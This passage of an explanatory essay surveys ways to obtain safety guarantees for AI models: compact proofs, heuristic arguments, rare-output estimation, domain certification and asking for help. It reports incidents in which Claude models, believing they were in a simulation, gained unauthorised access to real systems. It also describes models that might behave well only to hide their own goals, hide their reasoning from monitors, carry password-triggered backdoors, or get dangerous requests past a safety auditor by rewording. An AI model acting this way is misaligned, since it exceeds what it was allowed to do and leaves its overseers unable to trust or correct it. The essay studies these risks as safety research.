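This forecast is useful for deciding whether to release a model, but it isn't a guarantee. The pattern might not continue beyond the data, and the method assumes that test questions and users' questions come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest that data from a trial release could help with the second problem, though not with later changes in what people ask. Rare failures on familiar kinds of question are therefore easier to predict than failures on new kinds.

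### When a supposed simulation was real

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three security tests. It had disclosed a fourth such incident by September 9. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

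Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also describes a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions online.

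In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the models mistook real systems for fake ones, whereas people who study fake opportunities usually worry that a model will recognise them as fake. Training on many artificial emergencies might make this mistake more common, if a model learns that extraordinary situations are usually tests.

The incidents are also an example of learning from mistakes. People found out what had happened, the models could still be corrected, and Anthropic changed its practices within weeks. Nobody had guaranteed in advance that the harm would be limited enough to allow this.

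### Optimists and pessimists about alignment

Leike thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable, mainly because simple remedies have worked well. In automated audits, each of Anthropic's main models in 2025 behaved better than the one before, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too. He argues that people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. In his view, such a system would develop gradually out of current models, so people could adjust its safeguards as they go.

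Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude worked on ten kinds of failure that people already knew how to measure, including deception and privacy violations. For all ten, Claude found training methods that improved the target benchmarks without making the models less capable.

Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, agrees that current models are fairly well aligned. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that the failures so far have been the easy kind, because people could read what the model did, see that it was wrong and try again. He worries most about models that learn to pursue goals over long periods, such as running a business for profit, because such training rewards gaining resources and influence. A model trained this way might develop goals of its own and behave well only to protect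 them. Early in 2024 he put the chance that this would become a catastrophic problem at 20–25%. He thinks it has hardly come up so far only because developers have done little training of this kind.

There is also a more theoretical reason to expect a model's abilities to carry over better than its values. Suppose a model learns the false rule that most logarithms begin with the digit 2. When it designs a bridge, its calculations will go wrong, and it can find and correct the error. If it has instead learned to make users dependent on it, no observation will show that aim to be mistaken, and the model has no reason to correct it unless it already wants to. Success on new mathematical problems is therefore weak evidence that a model's values will generalise well, though this argument doesn't show that they will generalise badly.

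Leike and Hubinger disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Leike also says that current work is "on easy mode" because people can still understand what models produce, and that nobody has solved the problem of aligning models whose actions people can't follow. They disagree about how much we can learn about the hard cases from success with the easy ones, and whether AI researchers will be ready to help before the hard ones arrive.

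Models are becoming harder to check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

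## Ways to obtain a guarantee, with and without understanding the model

A proof about a model's behaviour would be very useful when people can no longer judge the model by reading its answers or its reasoning. A proof about the network's weights can cover inputs that nobody has tried, but finding one may require knowing what the weights do. A bound based on test scores does not require understanding the network, but it no longer holds when the distribution changes. Other guarantees also do not require this understanding, because they restrict the model's outputs or hand difficult cases to a person.

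### A proof about a network that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, they were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

Each network has a single attention head, which gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 39 and the others are small, 40 gets about 77% of the weight and 39 gets nearly all the rest.

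There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so anyone can prove a network's accuracy by running it on all of them. This doesn't require understanding the network, but it quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs.

Knowing the structure of the network makes a shorter proof possible. In the input (12, 40, 7, 25), the last number needs separate treatment because the network gives its answer at that position. The 12 and the 7 are distractions. Since attention averages over positions, a mixture of them can't push the network further towards a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. So it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on all the relevant simpler inputs, such as (12, 40, 12, 25) and (7, 40, 7, 25), it must be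 right on the original. The number of cases is now on the order of 64 cubed, even for longer inputs.

Even shorter proofs bound each part of the network separately. They assume the worst case for each part, even when those worst cases could never occur together.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
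| Bound the parts separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining the parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all. None can overstate a network's accuracy, so the lower figures reflect cruder reasoning about the same networks. Among proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be tighter for networks whose attention depended more purely on the size of the numbers, as the explanation implies. Researchers can therefore use the bound to grade an explanation, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends.

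The proofs also account for the risk that an explanation tested only on familiar inputs may not hold on others. A program calculates from the weights how far the network could depart from the explanation, and lowers the bound accordingly. Gross and colleagues used the uniform distribution over all inputs, but the method extends to other distributions, including ones the network never trained on. Someone must specify the distribution exactly, which is easy for lists of numbers but hard for the questions people will ask a chatbot next year.

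### Small errors that add up

An explanation always leaves something out, and a proof based on it has to allow for the largest error that the omitted part could cause. Suppose a calculation contains 100 unexplained errors, each either +0.01 or -0.01. If they are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. Unless we can show that they cancel, the proof must allow for a total of 1.

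Gross and colleagues ran into a severe form of this problem. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. Replacing the product with its main pattern caused only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof established nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

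Depth makes this worse, as *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers of a network with one set of features. If the description is off by at most ε at one layer, then at the next layer it is off by at most

K · ε + (new error at this layer)

where K is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If K is 2 at each of ten layers, an error at the start can grow 1,024-fold.

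That work was meant to automate the proofs, which researchers had been writing by hand for each model and task. A general procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof would work for any model with a crosscoder. So far the bounds are informative for single layers of a small story-writing model, but not for the whole model.

Even the best-understood networks have not been fully explained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm their network used but did not explain how one of its layers carried out its part. A later team described that layer by listing its output for every input. The list is exact, but it is no shorter than running the network, so it would not shorten a proof.

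For language models, the available proofs cover mainly small changes to known sentences. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bound the gap between a sparse autoencoder and the model it describes when words are replaced with synonyms. In one of their examples, rewording a dangerous request changes the strongest features from growing a pathogen to workplace culture, so a safety auditor who relied on the features would let the request through. Retraining a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 for the worst case reduced the proved bound on this gap by about 90%. Even so, they could prove that features would survive rewording for only two or three of the 20 strongest.

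The instability may come partly from the model itself, which changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym. Ladner and Althoff also had to check one layer at a time, because their tools can't yet handle a whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has a similarly local aim, which is to extend findings about one input to a bounded neighbourhood around it.

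### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, now pursues heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs. A heuristic argument treats quantities as independent unless there is a known reason not to. For the 100 small errors, it would give a total of about 0.1.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates what this could achieve. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, all three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Observing all three together would take about 10¹⁸ random tests, but three million are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities.

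The estimate could be far too low, because the conditions may not be independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. A heuristic argument is therefore not a guarantee. ARC replies that such a connection must have a cause somewhere in the network's structure, and that a better explanation would include it. This is a conjecture, and even if it is true, someone would still have to find the explanation.

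ARC does not expect people to understand these explanations. Only an estimation algorithm would use them, so an explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard to read. The algorithm must never assume that inputs it hasn't examined resemble those it has. If a model behaves well on 100 test inputs, ordinary sampling suggests that it usually behaves well. ARC's kind of algorithm would not generalise beyond those 100 inputs without a structural reason. This restriction is valuable if a model might behave well in tests to mislead people.

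The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) showed that the approach works for simple networks with random weights. Its algorithm tracks an approximate distribution of activity from layer to layer without running the network on any input. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. But it relies on the weights being random and ignores the kind of structure that training creates.

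The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows that even very small trained networks are hard to understand fully. For a network with ten parameters that picks the smaller of two numbers, the researchers derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights, very close to the measured rate. They think they more or less understand a 32-parameter network that finds the second largest of three numbers. They have not managed this for a 432-parameter network that does the same with ten numbers, although they identified what several of its neurons compute.

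*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would also need to describe the inputs that real users send and define a catastrophe mathematically. ARC would probably have to monitor training too, because a finished network's workings could in principle be so obscured that nobody could recover them from the weights. The essay says that continued failure to find good examples on simple models would be "a huge red flag".

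### Estimating very small probabilities

ARC's work on rare outputs is closer to practical use. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small transformers on artificial inputs, such as random sequences of English words. For each type of input, they chose words that the model outputs with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs, then tested methods for estimating them with only about 65,000 runs.

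Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare output by deliberately oversampling the inputs that produce it, then correcting for the change. Suppose a model outputs a certain word for one input in ten million. Researchers change the input distribution so that each input that produces the word is a million times as likely as before, and the word now appears for one input in ten. Dividing that rate by a million recovers the original probability.

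The other kind of method, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find any input that produces the word. In one version, Wu and Hilton split each record of the network's activity into two parts and assumed the parts were independent. They then paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Importance sampling gave better estimates in these experiments, but it fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. For example, it would fail on a model that misbehaves only after a secret password. Wu and Hilton use SHA-256 as an example, a function that scrambles its input into a 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but it is easy to estimate that a random input has a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶ of producing it.

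These methods could help with distribution shift if researchers start from a distribution broad enough to include anything the model might receive. Even if some inputs became a million times as likely in use, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a catastrophic output would rise to at most one in a million, provided the estimate is right.

So far the methods cover only inputs whose words are drawn independently and outputs of a single token. A dangerous plan would involve long stretches of text and actions in the world. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) tries another way to estimate small probabilities, by multiplying the chances of passing each of a series of thresholds. For example, if there are nine thresholds and the chance of passing each is one in ten, the chance of passing them all is one in a billion.

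### Restricting what a chatbot can output

Some guarantees require no explanation of the model. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to limit the chance that a chatbot goes off topic, whatever a user types. A health service might want this guarantee for a chatbot that people keep trying to trick into helping with tax fraud.

They pair a large language model L with a small guide model G, which they train only on text about the permitted topic. The guide calculates how likely an answer y is without seeing the user's prompt x. The large model proposes an answer of N tokens, and the system accepts it only if

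L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y)

where the developer chooses k, and a lower value is stricter. If the system rejects the answer, the large model proposes another, up to T times in all, after which the system declines to respond.

It follows that the probability of the system giving any particular answer y is at most

T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

In each of the T attempts, the large model proposes y with probability L(y | x), and the system can accept y only if that probability is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). This bound doesn't depend on the prompt x, so rewording the prompt can't raise it.

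With k = 2, the system accepts an answer if the large model gives each token, on average, at most four times the probability that the guide does. Suppose the large model gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.1. If the guide gives each token 0.05, the ratio is 2 and the system accepts the answer. If the guide gives 0.01, as it might for tax advice, the ratio is 10 and the system rejects it. For an off-topic answer of 20 such tokens, the bound with a single attempt is about 10⁻²⁸.

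This bound holds for every prompt, so it needs no assumption about how use differs from training. But it limits the probability of only one exact answer at a time, and there are far too many ways to phrase tax advice to add up the bounds for all of them. Emde and colleagues therefore take the worst case over a finite collection of off-topic answers. They suggest that a system with ten requests a second should aim for a bound of about one in a billion if its operator can tolerate one answer from the collection a year. But if the collection holds 1,000 answers and each one reaches that bound, the total probability is one in a million per request, or about 315 such answers a year.

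The system also rejects some legitimate answers. In one set of tests, Emde and colleagues chose k so that the system rejected 10% of on-topic answers. An answer can be on topic but still wrong, as when a health chatbot recommends a fatal dose.

### Asking for help

A system can also detect when it is in a situation its training has not prepared it for. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter and now finds a vase in the way. Its training data are compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, so further reasoning about those data cannot determine which it is. Plaut proposes that the robot ask a person and do something safe until it gets an answer.

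A simple case shows how asking a person for advice could support a guarantee. Suppose every input is a number between 0 and 1, and advice for one input is also safe for any input within 0.01 of it. A system that asks whenever a new input is more than 0.01 from every input it has already asked about will never act unsafely, and it will ask at most 100 questions, however long it runs. But if each input consists of ten such numbers, it might need up to 10²⁰ questions.

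Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell prove more general results in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, again assuming that knowledge carries over between similar inputs. In general, an algorithm must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or face near-certain catastrophe. But if the person it asks follows a rule that an ordinary online learner could learn, an algorithm can ask less and less often while its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the person's own.

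In practice, it is hard for an agent to know when to ask for help. Plaut and colleagues tested this on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and skilfully made its way to the right-hand wall. Some specialised methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random, apparently because they were designed for less subtle changes than a small coin in a new place.

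One of the two best methods gave the agent a fixed chance of asking for help at every step, so the longer a level took, the more likely the agent was to have asked. Plaut notes that this works only because walking to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. An agent that quickly does something irreversible would not benefit. An agent that wants to avoid supervision might not ask. Plaut presents the approach as part of training a cooperative agent and does not propose it for detecting uncooperative ones.

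### A trusted model of the world

Gross and colleagues cite a more ambitious proposal, *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification in the world model, either with certainty or with a stated probability.

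An AI that controls a drug pump might have to prove that each dose it proposes will keep the drug concentration in the patient's blood below a dangerous level. Nobody would need to understand how the AI chose the dose, because the pump would deliver only doses with a valid proof.

The guarantee depends on the world model. If it leaves out an interaction with another drug, the proof can be flawless and the patient can still die. In general,

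chance of harm ≤ chance of harm if the world model is right + chance that it is wrong in a way that matters

If the proof bounds the first term at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong, the overall bound on the chance of failure is only about 1%. For a pump, a bridge or a computer chip, engineers may know enough to make the second term small. For an AI that advises a government or runs a company, the world model would have to cover people's reactions, and the specification would have to define harm. The out-of-distribution problem has then moved from the AI to the world model, which is an improvement if people can inspect and test the world model more easily than the AI.

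### Whether people have to run an agent to predict it

*The limited upside of interpretability* raises a more general objection to predicting an AI from its internals. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years, but ecosystems seem not to allow such shortcuts, because so many parts interact that no simplified model can predict the result faster than the system produces it. It argues that an advanced AI in a complex environment will probably be "computationally irreducible" in the same way. If so, the most efficient way to learn what the AI will do is to run it in that exact environment.

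In the comments below the essay, Erik replied that useful predictions don't have to be detailed. Nobody can predict every move of AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, without running it, but anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Beth objected that the argument would also apply to people, who are complex too, yet we can predict a lot of what they will do from their goals and habits.

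The essay's author largely agreed with both, but doubted that a simplified account of an AI's aims would stay valid in an unknown environment. A further reply was that only fundamental physics can guarantee that its simplified models hold in new conditions, and that chemistry manages well without such a guarantee. This is a good defence of interpretability as a source of evidence, but a weaker one of interpretability as a source of guarantees, since people want a guarantee to establish validity in new conditions.

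Running the AI is not a full alternative, because the environment may not exist yet and the run itself may be dangerous. A guarantee can also be much easier to obtain than a prediction. Nobody can predict the trillionth output of a good random number generator without running it, but if its last step takes the remainder after division by 100, every output will be below 100. Domain certification works similarly, since its bound comes from a simple check at the end, without predicting what the large model will propose. Irreducibility therefore doesn't rule out guarantees about properties that a simple step can enforce. But no such step is available for preventing serious harm, because whether an action causes it usually depends on the rest of the world.

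### Whether proofs can scale

So far, proofs that use an understanding of the model have not scaled to large models. Compact proofs give informative bounds for toy transformers and single layers, and ARC is still working on networks with a few hundred parameters.

In a 2023 debate, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Lucius Bushnaq argued that large networks must be simpler than they look. He reasoned that a network with more weights than training examples could not generalise unless the algorithm inside it had a much shorter description than the weights. He thought researchers find networks messy because they look at individual neurons, which is like trying to understand a laptop's software one transistor at a time.

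Charbel-Raphaël Segerie thought it would be easier to write a transparent program from scratch than to extract one from a large network. Researchers had studied how GPT-2 chooses between "John" and "Mary" when continuing a sentence, and their account of this one choice was already huge and still incomplete.

Bushnaq's argument gives a reason to keep looking, but a short description doesn't ensure a short proof. SHA-256 has a short definition, but its outputs are unpredictable in practice. The short algorithm may also differ from the one people intended.

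AI has now produced computer-checked proofs of famous conjectures, so people may soon not need to write each compact proof by hand. Automation would not help where a bound is loose because nobody knows why the small errors cancel, and if Gross and colleagues are right, there may often be no short reason to find. Developers could instead build networks, or tools for describing them, that leave smaller errors to begin with. The crosscoder researchers took a step in this direction by penalising interactions between features during training. On average, the strongest feature's share of the activity at each neuron rose from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in the crosscoder's description. However, the penalty changed only the crosscoder, and the trade-offs of training a leading language model for easier proofs are unknown.
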